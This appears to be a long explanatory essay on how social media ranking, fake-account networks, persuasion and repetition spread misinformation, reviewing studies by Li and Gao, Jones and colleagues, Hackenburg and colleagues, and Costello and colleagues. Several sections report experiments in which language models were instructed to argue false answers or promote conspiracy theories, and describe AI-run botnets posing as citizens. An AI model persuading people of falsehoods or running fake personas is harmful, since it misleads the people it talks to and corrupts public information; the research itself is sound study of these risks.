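In *Comparing information diffusion mechanisms by matching on cascade size* (2021), Jonas Juul and Johan Ugander reanalysed the data. A cascade is the tree of reposts that grows from one original post. Large cascades are nearly always deeper and broader than small ones, whatever they are about, so Juul and Ugander compared false and true cascades of the same size. The differences in shape almost disappeared. False news had larger cascades, as one would expect if each person who saw a false story was slightly more likely to pass it on. It had not been spreading by a special route, such as long chains of person-to-person sharing.

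A slight difference in how often people reshare a post can double how far it spreads. If each share leads on average to 0.8 further shares, the average cascade contains 5 shares in total. If each share leads to 0.9, the average cascade contains 10.

Li and Gao's own data seem to point the other way. They used 40 million X posts about the 2024 US election and labelled posts by whether they linked to an untrustworthy source (an outlet that repeatedly publishes misinformation) or a mainstream one. Among 18,884 labelled original posts, those linking to untrustworthy sources received on average a third as many impressions as those linking to mainstream outlets. The two findings are compatible, because one compares false stories with true stories and the other compares outlets, and well-known outlets have advantages unrelated to any single claim. Still, anyone who says that falsehood dominates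 social media should be able to explain this gap.

### Likes in place of replies

To explain how the formula helps untrustworthy sources, Li and Gao divide reactions to a post into fast ones (likes and reposts), which take one click and often no reading, and slow ones (replies and quotes), which require the user to write something. The formula adds the two kinds together, so enough of one can make up for a lack of the other, which Li and Gao call "engagement fungibility". With the 2023 weights, 27 extra percentage points of like probability compensated for one missing point of reply probability.

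Reactions to posts from untrustworthy sources are mostly of the fast kind, which should benefit those posts. Li and Gao compared posts with the same total engagement. Replies made up 33.0% of the replies, reposts and quotes on posts from untrustworthy sources, compared with 46.4% on posts from mainstream ones. Both groups had about the same number of likes. Li and Gao do not find that untrustworthy sources draw more engagement overall.

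They couldn't change X's feed, so they simulated it. They trained a small version of the ranker on the election posts, adjusted the simulation until its engagement patterns matched the real ones, and then changed only the scoring formula. Altering the weights did little good. Of 2,083 ways of dividing the weight among replies, quotes, reposts and likes, 74.3% moved exposure towards untrustworthy sources. In the simulation, the new reply and quote weights from August 2026 hardly changed the order of posts or the balance between the two kinds of source, so the worked example above probably exaggerates the practical effect of cutting the reply weight.

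A different kind of formula had a larger effect. Li and Gao's threshold rule multiplies the old score by a number between 0 and 1, which is small when the predicted replies and quotes contribute too little:

S′ = S × σ((S_slow − θ) / k)

S_slow is the part of the score that comes from replies and quotes, θ is the threshold, k sets how sharply the rule takes effect, and σ is a standard S-shaped function that rises from 0 to 1. In the example, S_slow is 0.135 for post A and 0.027 for post B. With θ set at 0.08 and k at 0.03, values chosen only for illustration, A keeps 86% of its score and B keeps 15%. A then scores 0.185 and B scores 0.034, so B would need many more likes to catch up.

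In the simulation, with a high threshold, the rule cut untrustworthy sources' share of exposure by 8.1% and raised the mainstream share by 6.4%. Together these figures imply that the untrustworthy share fell from about 44% of the total to about 41%. Li and Gao describe this as narrowing a "gap", which is confusing because mainstream sources were already ahead and the rule extended their lead. They found no loss of engagement, largely because the rule left the top tenth of posts unchanged. That will reassure a platform, but it also means the rule would do little about a false claim that is already among the day's most popular posts.

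Fungibility may not explain the whole effect. If the problem is that likes and reposts stand in for replies, giving likes and reposts no weight should largely fix it, but in the simulation this achieved only 6.9% of what the threshold rule did. Li and Gao also tested a placebo that applied a similar threshold to predicted likes and reposts instead of replies and quotes. By their figures, it achieved roughly two thirds of the effect. Much of the benefit may therefore come from holding back posts predicted to draw little engagement of any kind. Li and Gao correctly answer that the two rules demoted different posts, and that theirs demoted posts more when one-click reactions made up more of the score, but this is a narrower point than whether fungibility explains the whole effect.

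The simulated ranker is also far cruder than the real one, using 18 facts about each post and its author instead of several thousand. The simulated authors never change what they write.

The most important limit is that the labels describe sources rather than individual claims. When Li and Gao had a language model judge 400 posts individually, the threshold rule demoted the posts it judged misleading slightly less than the rest. The result was similar for 851 posts with Community Notes, the corrections that X users write and rate. Replies made up a larger share of predicted engagement for these posts than for similar posts without notes, perhaps because people were arguing with them. A reply takes more effort than a like, but it can as easily be an insult or a correction as a thoughtful answer.

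The evidence for the premise about reach is mixed at the level of sources and fairly strong at the level of individual claims. Mainstream outlets drew more engagement, so engagement is a rough guide to which outlets are reliable. But Li and Gao conclude that predictions of engagement contain little information about whether a particular claim is true. A formula built from those predictions therefore can't reliably hold back false claims, whatever weights X chooses.

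### What people say they want to see

*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (2025), an audit by Smitha Milli, Micah Carroll and colleagues, compared the posts that Twitter's engagement-based ranking algorithm chose for each user with those they would have seen in chronological order, and asked users about individual posts. The algorithm selected more emotionally charged posts and more posts hostile to the other political side. Users said these posts made them feel worse about their opponents. Platforms often defend this kind of ranking by saying that it gives people what they want, but users did not prefer the political posts that the algorithm picked for them.

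The probabilities in X's formula are forecasts of behaviour, so a post that people are likely to click on scores higher whether or not they are glad to have seen it. Clicks may reveal people's wishes better than their answers to a questionnaire do, since few of us like to admit that we enjoy a quarrel. But people also click on things they don't want more of, just as drivers slow down to look at a car crash.

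Milli and colleagues also tried ranking posts by what users said they wanted. This reduced the anger and hostility, but it risked showing people more of their own side's views, so it isn't an obvious improvement for a group that needs to hear opposing evidence. Bridging, which rewards posts that win approval from people who usually disagree, is meant to avoid that trade-off.

The pattern has apparently continued since the old code was replaced. Bonk (2026), in *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, reported a newer audit in August. Ragebait is material posted to make people angry, and a true story can do that as well as an invented one. These audits therefore support the claim that posts that draw more reactions reach more people, but they don't show how much of the extra reach goes to misinformation. Some earlier audits that Li and Gao cite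 did find that Twitter's algorithm amplified untrustworthy sources in particular.

### What authors learn from the ranking

A ranked feed also affects which posts get written, because authors can see how many views and likes each post gets and adjust. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that researchers have focused on whether a ranked feed changes its readers and have neglected how it changes what people write. As authors learn which messages the ranking rewards, the supply of posts changes for everyone, including people who never use the ranked feed.

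The effect could be large even if the reward is small. Suppose that a tenth of the posts on some subject are provocative and the rest are careful, that a provocative post gets 20% more reach than a careful one, and that every month authors copy each style in proportion to its total reach. The odds that a post is provocative then grow by 20% each month, from 1 to 9 at the start to about even after a year.

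Suppose a researcher arrives at the end of that year and moves some users to a chronological feed. About 50% of the posts they see are provocative, compared with about 54% in the ranked feed. The researcher correctly reports that ranking makes a difference of four percentage points, but the experiment doesn't measure the rise from 10% to 50% because it affected both groups. This is why Clementson thinks that weak or inconsistent results from experiments on users' opinions are compatible with serious damage to the supply of information.

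A weakness of the argument is that people can use it to explain away any disappointing experiment. Clementson's article is a commentary, and the numbers above are invented, so neither shows how fast authors adapt or whether they become less accurate when they do. Testing the argument would require comparing whole communities, or periods before and after a change in ranking, rather than users who draw on the same posts.

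There is decent evidence that authors at least pay attention to how the feed ranks posts. Four days after X published its weights in August, Hutchinson's article presented them to marketers as a guide to posting, with copied links at the top of the list. By late November, according to Mick, X had created labels for posts that fish for replies, shares or clicks, and its code contained a reference to a check for "copy link bait". A post with the reply label is supposed to get no credit for predicted replies, though Mick could not confirm that this rule was in force.

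People with no political aims have learned the same lesson. Appel, Kim and colleagues, in *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections*, studied 36 groups that used fake or misleading accounts on Facebook and Instagram to make money. Many operated from the Balkans and South Asia. Politics and social issues were their most frequent topics on Facebook, making up 32% of their posts there. Meta, which owns both platforms, had selected the groups because they posted at least some political material, but this doesn't explain why they posted so much. They presumably did so because it drew clicks.

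### Counterfeit reactions

If reach depends on reactions, a person who can fake reactions can increase a post's reach. The 2023 ranker based its predictions partly on earlier engagement with a post and its author, so accounts that liked and reposted one another could inflate the prediction for a post. They could also mislead readers directly, because readers may take 5,000 likes as a sign that many people found a post convincing, even if one person controls all the accounts.

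Outsiders usually can't tell how many people such operations reach, because only the platform has records of what each user saw. Appel and colleagues used Meta's records to examine 49 deceptive networks, 36 seeking money and 13 with strategic or political aims, during the eight months around the 2020 US election. The networks reached at least 37 million American adults on Facebook, 15% of its active US users, and 3 million on Instagram. Three networks accounted for over 70% of the people reached, while many of the others reached almost nobody.

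The most successful political network belonged to Rally Forge, a marketing firm working for the conservative group Turning Point USA. Its staff posted thousands of messages from accounts with invented names, posing as ordinary citizens. Those accounts reached only 1.3 million people directly, but through reshares by real users the network reached 13 million. Across all the networks, fewer than 6% of the Facebook users who saw a post passed it on. So a small minority of real users did most of the distribution, without knowing who had written the posts.

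These figures don't show that 37 million people were misled. The networks deceived people about who was speaking, but what they said was not always false. One group from Kosovo, for example, copied Fox News articles. For people who saw any of this material in the six weeks before the election, it made up on average 0.3% of the political content they viewed on Facebook. Exposure was also uneven, with 1% of Facebook's users accounting for 55% of all views of the material.

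It is also unclear how much the ranking contributed. In a related experiment, users whose feeds were chronological or left out reshared posts saw less from the deceptive networks. But they also used Facebook less overall, and too few of them had encountered the networks for Appel and colleagues to separate the effect of the changed feed from the effect of using Facebook less.

In 2020, running a convincing fake citizen's account still required a person to write the posts, and language models have since removed most of that work. In *Anatomy of an AI-powered malicious social botnet* (2023), Kai-Cheng Yang and Filippo Menczer described 1,140 Twitter accounts that posted text from ChatGPT and replied to and reposted one another. They found the accounts only because some had posted the chatbot's refusals by mistake. In July 2024 the US Justice Department announced that it had searched 968 X accounts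 belonging to a Russian operation that used AI software to create fictitious people, many of them presented as Americans. Neither case has a viewer count like the one for 2020, so it is hard to say whether such operations reach more people than Rally Forge did or are just cheaper to run.

The change matters for Li and Gao's argument that their threshold rule would be harder to manipulate than the present formula because replies and quotes are harder to fake than likes. That was a good argument when every reply needed a human author. X now has automatic labels for "fast reply spam" and "llm slop", which Mick says can mute an account's replies for 30 days. Making replies the condition for wide reach also gives people a stronger reason to have a language model write them.

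## Whether truth has an advantage in persuasion

Even if a ranked feed does little to hold back falsehoods, readers might compensate by finding true claims more convincing than false ones. The second premise is that they don't reliably do this. Testing it requires experiments on people rather than a reading of the platform's code.

### Symmetric and asymmetric means

A means of persuasion is symmetric if it works equally well for true and false claims, and asymmetric if it works better for one. The psychiatrist Scott Alexander introduced the distinction in *Guided By The Beauty Of Our Weapons* (2017), which describes asymmetric weapons as stronger in the hands of "the good guys". Violence is symmetric because a punch hurts the same no matter who throws it. Rhetoric is also symmetric, since it worked for both Martin Luther King and Hitler.

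Alexander was answering the journalist Tim Harford, who had suggested using engaging documentaries to interest people in facts. A health agency can film a smoker dying of lung cancer, but a tobacco company can film a man who got cancer from asbestos and recovered thanks to tobacco-funded research. If the film-makers are equally good, both films will convince people. Alexander says that whichever side wins this way does so "by coincidence", because the other side might have hired the better director.

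He thinks argument is different because logic, properly used, can only prove things that are true. He knows that most quarrels are nothing like this, and he sets minimum conditions for a debate that could be productive:

- Two people with opposing views talk to each other, and each listens.
- Both have chosen to be there.
- Both accept that they might be the one who is wrong.
- No audience is keeping score, and they can look up simple facts.
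- They agree on what the question is and stick to it.

Even then, Alexander expects little from any single conversation. When he argued on his blog against voting for Donald Trump in 2016, several Trump supporters replied that the case was good but hadn't changed their vote, which Alexander counts as progress. He thinks truth is a "weak signal" that people detect only by pooling many imperfect judgements over a long time.

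A social media feed meets almost none of these conditions. People who argue under a viral post have an audience, seldom chose each other and rarely stay on the subject. Alexander would agree, so this limits where his claim applies but doesn't refute it.

A more serious objection is that logic determines whether a conclusion follows from its premises but doesn't supply the premises. If one side chooses the evidence, as in selective sharing, argument can be quite effective at promoting a falsehood.

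An asymmetry can also favour the wrong side, as Davis Kingsley warns in a post that LessWrong's *Asymmetric Weapons* summarises. For example, people who don't mind lying have the advantage of being able to make things up.

### Why falsehood might win, and why truth might

Someone who invents a claim can design it to be new, simple and exciting. The false name in Southport came with a brief story about a boat and a watch list. The true account was duller and could not yet answer the obvious question of who the suspect was. In a passage that Alexander quotes, Harford complains that important truths are often "stale and dull" while engaging falsehoods are easy to produce.

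False claims also take less effort to make than to refute. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives an example. In several conversations, a language model got the scale wrong when describing the Earth shrunk to the size of a billiard ball, and in one it put the height of Everest at about 0.15 mm. Reading that claim takes two seconds. To refute it, a listener needs the height of Everest (8.85 km), the diameter of the Earth (about 12,740 km) and the diameter of the ball (57 mm), and has to calculate that 57 × 8.85 / 12,740 is about 0.04 mm. Most people would not challenge the claim. The model was defending the correct answer, so careless claims can support true conclusions as well.

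A true claim, however, can survive checking. It also fits with everything else that is true, whereas a false claim has to conflict with something, but this only helps a listener who can notice the conflict. In one of Jones and colleagues' questions, a sourdough starter doubles in size every day, and people have to say when it was half the size it reached on day 10. The answer is day 9. Models instructed to defend day 5 gave up in 54% of conversations, because anyone who doubles the day-5 starter five more times can see that it ends up far too big. Across all the questions, models abandoned a false answer in 8% of conversations and a true one in only 1 of 1,467. But on 11 of the 30 questions, no model ever gave up.

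Finally, people who defend the truth don't have to invent anything, and invention seems to be hard for people. In a study by Jones and colleagues, participants acting as persuaders did worst when defending falsehoods they did not believe. When they had to argue against their own earlier answer, they succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When they argued for their own answer, the gap was much smaller, with success rates of 56% for true answers and 43% for false ones.

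### Four experiments with right answers

Jones and colleagues ran experiments to test whether people learn to trust good advisers and distrust bad ones, and whether truth helps an adviser persuade. Participants answered 30 two-choice questions about physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and rated their confidence in each answer. The questions were hard enough that people got only about half right.

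Each participant then discussed five of the questions with an adviser, for up to five minutes each, and could change their answer afterwards. The adviser had to defend an assigned answer, whether true or false. Depending on the participant's group, the adviser defended the correct answer in all, half or none of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant. Only some participants learned the correct answer after each conversation. The adviser was the language model GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments, and either GPT-5 or another participant in the fourth.

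The table gives the share of people who switched to the adviser's answer in the fifth conversation.

| Participant's view of the fifth question | Told the right answers? | Adviser had been right four times | Adviser had been wrong four times |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsure (experiment 1) | Yes | 95% | 61% |
| Unsure (experiment 2) | No | 90% | 89% |
| Sure, and correct (experiment 3) | Yes | 67% | 21% |
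| Sure, and correct (experiment 3) | No | 38% | 48% |

People learned to discount an adviser who kept getting things wrong only when they received feedback. Without feedback, the adviser who had always been wrong was at least as persuasive as the one who had always been right, though the gap between 38% and 48% is small enough to be chance. Trust in the models was high from the first conversation, and only evidence of mistakes reduced it. Jones and colleagues had expected people to start out wary and come to trust an adviser who proved reliable.

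The 67% figure is less reassuring than it looks. In the third experiment, the adviser's last piece of advice was always false, so these people gave up a correct answer, one they had typically been about 95% sure of, because the adviser had been right before. Their trust was reasonable, but it made them easier to mislead. Feedback protects people from an adviser who is usually wrong, but someone who wants to deceive them once, about something important, has good reason to be accurate until then.

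Even without feedback, people were less likely to be persuaded by falsehoods. In the first four conversations of the third experiment, advisers defending the truth changed the minds of 81% of those who disagreed with them, while advisers defending a falsehood changed the minds of only 48%. Yet the people who had resisted these falsehoods followed the same adviser just as readily in the fifth conversation, so they had rejected individual claims without concluding that the adviser was a bad source.

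### Where the truth advantage appeared

In the first two experiments, each participant was unsure about the fifth question, and true answers had no advantage on it. In the first experiment, advisers persuaded 76% of people when they defended the truth and 82% when they defended a falsehood, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the fourth experiment, where people were confident, human advisers succeeded 65% of the time with the truth and 33% with a falsehood. GPT-5 succeeded 78% of the time with the truth and 63% with a falsehood, a gap that might also be due to chance.

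Jones and colleagues then pooled the conversations in which the adviser's record could not distort the comparison. Truth gave the models an advantage of about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their first answer, and about 17 points among those who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the difference arose because people whose first answer was right became hard to persuade when they were confident in it. So the truth advantage in these experiments mostly reflects what people already knew. Few first answers were both confident and right, since participants gave only 21% of them with at least 90% confidence, and 45% of those were wrong.

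Truth's advantage also depended on discussion. Some participants saw only a one-line hint claiming that a particular answer was correct, and false hints persuaded them about as often as true ones. A post in a feed is usually more like a hint than a five-minute conversation.

A short calculation shows how much a truth advantage is worth to a listener. Suppose an adviser is equally likely to be defending a true answer or a false one. Once the listener is convinced, the odds that the answer is true are

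P(convinced | true) / P(convinced | false)

For the human advisers in the fourth experiment, this ratio is 65/33, or about 2 to 1, so a person who has just changed their mind has about a 66% chance of having moved to the truth. For GPT-5, which was more persuasive than the human advisers, the ratio is 78/63, so the chance is about 55%, only slightly better than a coin toss.

An edge that small could still add up, as Alexander hopes. If 101 people each independently had a 55% chance of reaching the right answer, the majority would be right about 84% of the time. But that figure doesn't apply to people who consult the same model, because their answers are not independent.

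These were low-stakes puzzles, and participants had no financial reason to get them right. The pooled analysis was also exploratory, so the 17 points are a good hypothesis more than a firm estimate. The models may have argued better for the true answer only because it was nearly always the one they would have given if asked neutrally. If so, a model that had learned a falsehood would have the same advantage in defending it.

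### Why earlier studies found more

An earlier quiz experiment appears to show a far larger truth advantage. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) paid quiz takers for correct answers and human persuaders for successful persuasion. Other quiz takers chatted with Claude 3.5 Sonnet instead. They chose the answer Claude defended 88.6% of the time when that answer was correct and 45.7% of the time when it was wrong.

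Most of that gap arises because people who would have chosen the correct answer anyway count as complying with a truthful persuader, and people who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the questions right. Compared with people answering alone, there was no truth advantage. Truthful persuasion by Claude raised accuracy by 12.2 points, and deceptive persuasion lowered it by 15.1 points.

But the second measure favors deceptive persuaders. Only 29.8% of solo answers were wrong, so truthful persuaders had few answers to correct, while deceptive ones could target the 70.2% that were right. Claude corrected a net 41% of the wrong answers when truthful (12.2 out of 29.8) and changed a net 22% of the correct answers to wrong ones when deceptive (15.1 out of 70.2). By this measure, truth has an advantage of nearly two to one, and the advantage is slightly larger for human persuaders. This measure is also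 the closest to the one Jones and colleagues used, since they looked at people who disagreed with the adviser.

The remaining difference between the two studies may come from motivation. Liu and colleagues' quiz takers could earn money for correct answers, and they knew their partner might not be helpful. They also grew more resistant to the model's false arguments as the quiz went on, but not to its true ones.

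The strongest results for truth come from experiments with two persuaders. Khan and colleagues (2024), cited by Jones and colleagues, found that truth had a larger advantage when two debaters defended opposite answers in front of a judge than when a single consultant argued alone. With a single consultant, truth's advantage shrank as the consultant became more skilful. That makes sense, since less skilful advocates depend more on having a good case. The pattern is worrying if the advocates are language models that keep improving.

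### More facts, fewer of them true

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, December 2025) is the largest study of how language models persuade. In it, 76,977 British adults discussed political issues, 707 in all, with one of 19 models instructed to move them toward a particular stance. The researchers measured agreement with that stance on a 100-point scale and compared participants with people who had no such conversation.

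The researchers tried eight ways of instructing the models. Telling the model simply to be as persuasive as possible moved opinion by 8.3 points. Telling it to use facts and evidence worked best, at 10.6 points. Appeals to the listener's moral values did worse than the simple instruction. Tailoring the argument to the individual, which many people fear most, added less than half a point.

The model was more persuasive when it made more checkable claims. Each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points of extra persuasion, and the density of claims explained 44% of the variation in persuasiveness between the study's conditions.

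The claims became less accurate as their number grew, so truth may not gain an advantage from people responding to evidence. When the March 2025 version of GPT-4o was told to use facts, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. That version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Perhaps a model that has to produce 25 factual claims in one conversation runs out of accurate ones.

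Falsehood seems to have been a by-product of this, not the cause of the persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to use fabricated information, its accuracy fell a little further but it became no more persuasive. One kind of additional training made models nearly 5 points more accurate without measurably changing their persuasiveness. Listeners appear to have responded to the amount of evidence and hardly at all to its quality.

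The stances were political opinions, most of them without a correct answer, so the study does not measure the truth advantage directly. It does show how the effort of refutation grows. In the most persuasive setup, the model made about 22 checkable claims per conversation, and about 30% of them, or six or seven, were inaccurate. A listener who doesn't know which ones are false would have to check them all. At five minutes per claim, that would take nearly two hours for a conversation that typically lasted nine minutes.

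### Talking people out of conspiracy theories, and into them

The best-known evidence that language models can persuade people of the truth comes from research on conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that conversations with GPT-4 durably reduced people's belief in a wide range of them. The result was hopeful because many people had assumed that evidence could not change believers' minds. It left open whether the model succeeded because it was right or because it was good at arguing.

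In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested whether truth has an advantage in persuasion. They asked 3,996 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, then had a model argue either for or against it. In a separate check, 91% of the theories were rated false, so arguing against them nearly always meant arguing for the truth.

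The first model was a version of GPT-4o without its safety training. Belief in the theory fell by 12.1 points on a 100-point scale when the model argued against it, which replicates the earlier finding, and rose by 13.6 points when the model argued for it. The ordinary version of GPT-4o gave similar results. People also rated the arguments for the theories as stronger and said they learned more new information from them. This fits the idea that being free to invent novel claims gives some advantage in persuasion.

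In the first experiment, arguing against the theory moved 16% of people by at least 40 points, while arguing for it moved only 7% that far, a difference the averages don't show. So the truth may be better at changing minds completely, even if it has no advantage in producing small changes.

The participants had chosen theories they were unsure about, and Jones and colleagues found almost no truth advantage among such people. The results do not show that a model could as easily convert someone with good reasons for rejecting a theory.

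Costello and colleagues then told the ordinary GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Its power to promote conspiracy theories fell from 11.9 points to about 4.6, while its power to argue against them hardly changed. In about 15% of the conversations where it was supposed to promote a theory, it didn't, and often it laid out the facts and argued against the theory instead. This is the best experimental support for Alexander's view that argument is asymmetric, but the asymmetry depends on somebody making sure that the premises are true, which a listener in the middle of a conversation usually can't do.

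Even accurate claims still moved people toward false theories. In the experiments without the truth rule, the most accurate quarter of the conversations promoting a theory raised belief in it by about 11 points. In a one-on-one conversation, the model could share facts selectively, stressing suggestive ones and leaving out their context.

Newer models differed widely. When told to promote the theory, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 each raised belief in it by 16 to 23 points. GPT-5.2, given the same instruction, argued against the theory in most conversations and so lowered belief by 14 points. Whether truth has an advantage in a conversation with an AI therefore depends partly on how its developer built it.

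Truth had a clearer advantage in what people were willing to repeat. Participants in the last experiment wrote a social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. The proportion who would post in favour of the theory fell by 24 percentage points after they heard the case against it, but rose by less than 9 points with any model after they heard the case for it. People may be more careful about what they say in public than about what they believe, since a false post can embarrass them. Nobody published these posts, but if people behave as they said they would, they would not share some of the falsehoods they are persuaded to believe.

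### Correct or merely convincing

Some writers on AI expect the gap between being right and being convincing to widen greatly. Wei Dai, a computer engineer who discussed AI "superpersuasion" with Forethought in *Could AI help solve philosophy*, imagines a system that produces the most convincing argument for any given conclusion and audience. If it works equally well for true and false conclusions, the ratio in the calculation above is 1, and being convinced is no longer evidence that the conclusion is true.

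People who understood this would have a good reason to stop listening to arguments from strangers. They might instead judge speakers by whether they seem to belong to the right group, which is a poor guide to truth. Everyone else would believe whatever the best-equipped persuader wanted, so argument would stop helping either group find the truth.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI development, describes a more gradual version. He expects both persuasion tools and defences against them to improve, with a modest overall loss to collective reasoning. He worries more about movements using the tools on their own members than about strangers converting one another. People might willingly use a system that made them more faithful to what they already believed, which would make each movement harder to argue with. He thinks even a small loss would matter, because a society that reasons a little worse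 is also worse at noticing its other problems.

An optimist can argue that if every side has equally good tools, the side with the better case should win, as in a trial with two excellent lawyers. The debate experiments lend this some support. Kokotajlo thinks it is possible but unlikely in general. He points out that science, business and sports betting seem to move toward the truth, whereas religion and politics don't. The difference looks very much like the one that feedback made for Jones and colleagues' participants, since a bookmaker who believes something false soon loses money.

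Others reply that persuasion has improved many times before, and that it should be judged against people's other abilities, including their ability to check claims. Education also makes people better at arguing, yet few would call it a threat to reasoning for that reason. This is a fair point, but people's ability to check claims may still not keep up with improvements in persuasion.

The effects measured so far are smaller than those in Dai's scenario. Hackenburg and colleagues estimated that a model trained with ten times as much computing power would be only about 1.6 points more persuasive. The most persuasive combination of methods they found moved opinion by about 16 points, which is a lot for one conversation but far short of controlling someone's mind. But they also found that additional training could matter more than size, so the next large gain could come without a larger model.

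Dai's worry is hardest to answer for questions whose answers nobody can check. A developer can test a model's answers about sourdough starters and reward the correct ones. Moral philosophy has no answer key, so a developer could train a model to be convincing about ethics without being able to train it to be correct. Dai would like a theory of what makes philosophical reasoning good, which he calls metaphilosophy, so that AI systems could use it to protect people from bad arguments. No such theory exists yet, and people would need a way to judge the arguments for it.

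### Feedback, time and an opponent

The experiments agree more than their headlines suggest. When people are unsure and hear only one persuader, a false claim convinces them about as well as a true one. This is enough to support the second premise, since people are unsure about most of what appears in their feeds. Truth has an advantage when people find out who was right, have time to think or check, and hear from someone who can answer the persuader.

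Readers get much more feedback on some subjects than on others. A bad weather forecast is obvious by the next day, but a false claim about the causes of crime may never be clearly disproved, and readers can follow the person who made it for years without learning that he is usually wrong. Southport was an easier case because the police denied the false name within a day. But people can only learn from feedback to distrust a source if they remember where they heard the claim.

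The effects of persuasion outlast the conversation. In Hackenburg and colleagues' first study, between 36% and 42% of the change that GPT-4o had produced remained a month later. Jones and colleagues' first participants, by contrast, spent an average of only 1.2 minutes on each conversation. Those who enjoy effortful thinking were somewhat harder to persuade, while those who claimed expertise in the subject were not. Stopping to think seems to help more than feeling knowledgeable, but people have little reason to stop while reading a feed.

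The opponent may be the most important of the three, and Milton asked for one in 1644. After the conversations that promoted conspiracy theories, Costello and colleagues told participants that the model had misled them, and a second conversation rebutted its false claims one by one. Belief fell by 19 points in the first experiment and ended up about 6 points lower than before the model had argued for the theory. This was close to an ideal correction because it came immediately, dealt with the exact claims each person had heard, and could not be scrolled past. AI systems have made such answers much less work to write, which removes part of the liar's advantage in effort, but they have not made the answers more likely to reach the people who saw the claim. X's personalised ranking even works against this, because it tends to hide a false claim from the sceptics most likely to answer it.

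## Why people accept or reject claims they meet

In the persuasion experiments, an adviser argued with each participant for several minutes. A post in a feed usually gets a few seconds of attention and contains no argument. If the third premise is right that such posts change beliefs, they must mostly do so by some means other than argument.

### Hearing it again

Repetition is the best-documented way that a claim becomes more believable. People tend to rate a statement as more true if they have seen or heard it before, which psychologists call the illusory truth effect. In a typical experiment, participants read statements whose truth they are unlikely to know, often while doing an unrelated task such as rating how interesting each one is. Later they rate the truth of each statement in a longer list that mixes the old statements with new ones. The effect is the difference between the average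 truth ratings of the old and new statements.

The usual explanation for why repetition makes a claim more believable is fluency. A sentence is easier to process the second time, and readers mistake that ease for a sign that it is true. Researchers have reversed the effect by leading participants to associate ease with falsehood, which supports this explanation. Under the newer referential theory, repetition strengthens the links in memory between the ideas in a statement. A reader who has seen several posts connecting the Southport attacker with a small boat will therefore find the next one coherent. Both accounts may be right, and under both a paraphrase can work as well as an exact copy, so repetition can make a rumour more believable even as its wording changes.

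Ye, Attali and colleagues (2026), in *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, pooled 182 studies with 31,184 participants. The smaller studies tended to report larger effects, a sign that some weak results were never published. After correcting for this, they estimated an average effect of g = 0.37, meaning that repeated statements were rated truer than new ones by an average of 0.37 standard deviations, a measure of how widely ratings vary. If the ratings follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen repeated statement would be rated truer than a new one about 60% of the time, compared with 50% if repetition had no effect.

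Most of those studies used trivia or general knowledge. For news headlines, the effect of repetition was only 0.17, or about 55%. When participants had to judge a statement's truth the first time they saw it, the effect was 0.10, too small to distinguish from zero, though this protection seems to wear off after about two days. Knowing the relevant facts or being paid to be accurate gives less protection than one might expect. True statements gained about as much from repetition as false ones.

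The effect also appears when statements are presented as social media posts. Stump, Hartmann and Klauer (2026), in *The robustness of repetition-based illusory truth and certainty effects*, had 165 people read plain statements and, after a five-minute break, judge them alongside new statements, all shown as Instagram posts. Repetition multiplied the odds that someone would call a statement true by almost seven. An increase of that size would raise the share of people who call a statement true from 30% to about 75%. Repetition also made people more confident in their answers. Showing the number of likes did not weaken the effect, although people were less inclined to believe posts with few likes, especially when the statements were new.

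Such a large effect probably depends on the material. The statements were neutral and very hard to judge, such as "A beaver can fell more than 200 trees in a year", and participants did no better than chance. People know more about most political claims, or at least have opinions about them.

Repetition can also make conspiracy theories more believable, but a single extra exposure has very little effect. In an earlier experiment, repetition raised belief in trivia about four times as much as belief in conspiracy claims. However, the conspiracy claims were also less plausible to begin with, which left their ratings less room to move. In *Does repetition increase perceived truth equally for conspiracy and trivia statements?*, Bowes and Fazio (2026) therefore matched each conspiracy claim with a false piece of trivia that people found equally believable. For instance, they paired the claim that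 vaccines contain tiny mind-control devices with the claim that a hurricane is a cyclone over land. Among 296 Americans, one repetition raised the average rating of the conspiracy claims from 2.83 to 2.91 on a six-point scale, and of the trivia from 2.80 to 2.95. The difference between those two increases could be due to chance.

### Trust, fit and loyalty

People can't check most of what they read, so they often judge the source instead. In Hear This Idea's *Dan Williams on How Persuasion Works*, the philosopher says listeners consider whether a speaker is likely to know about the subject and whether the speaker's interests match their own. He considers his mother extremely trustworthy, for example, but wouldn't believe her during a game of poker, when their interests conflict.

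Two large reviews of headline experiments differ on whether showing the source helps people tell true headlines from false ones. *Susceptibility to online misinformation* (Sultan, Tump and colleagues, 2024) combined the raw data from 31 American experiments and found that people did better when the source was visible. *Spotting false news and doubting true news* (Pfänder and Altay, 2025), which covers 40 countries, found no clear difference. However, it mostly compared separate experiments that differed in other ways too, which could hide a modest benefit.

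People also accept claims more readily when the claims fit what they already believe, and this can be reasonable. Suppose a newspaper is three times as likely to print a story if it is true as if it is false. Before seeing the story in the paper, one reader thought it had a 60% chance of being true, and another thought 10%. After seeing it, the first should put the chance at about 82% and the second at 25%. The first reader now accepts the story and the second still rejects it, though both have responded correctly to the same evidence.

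Group loyalty can produce the same pattern for a worse reason. Someone may accept a claim because it flatters their party, or because doubting it would make them look disloyal. Observers can't easily distinguish this from a difference in prior beliefs, since in both cases people accept what suits their side.

### Distracted readers and partisan readers

The last route is inattention. A reader may know enough to reject a claim but never stop to ask whether it is true. Researchers disagree about how much belief in misinformation comes from inattention and how much from motivated reasoning, which means handling evidence to reach the conclusion one wants.

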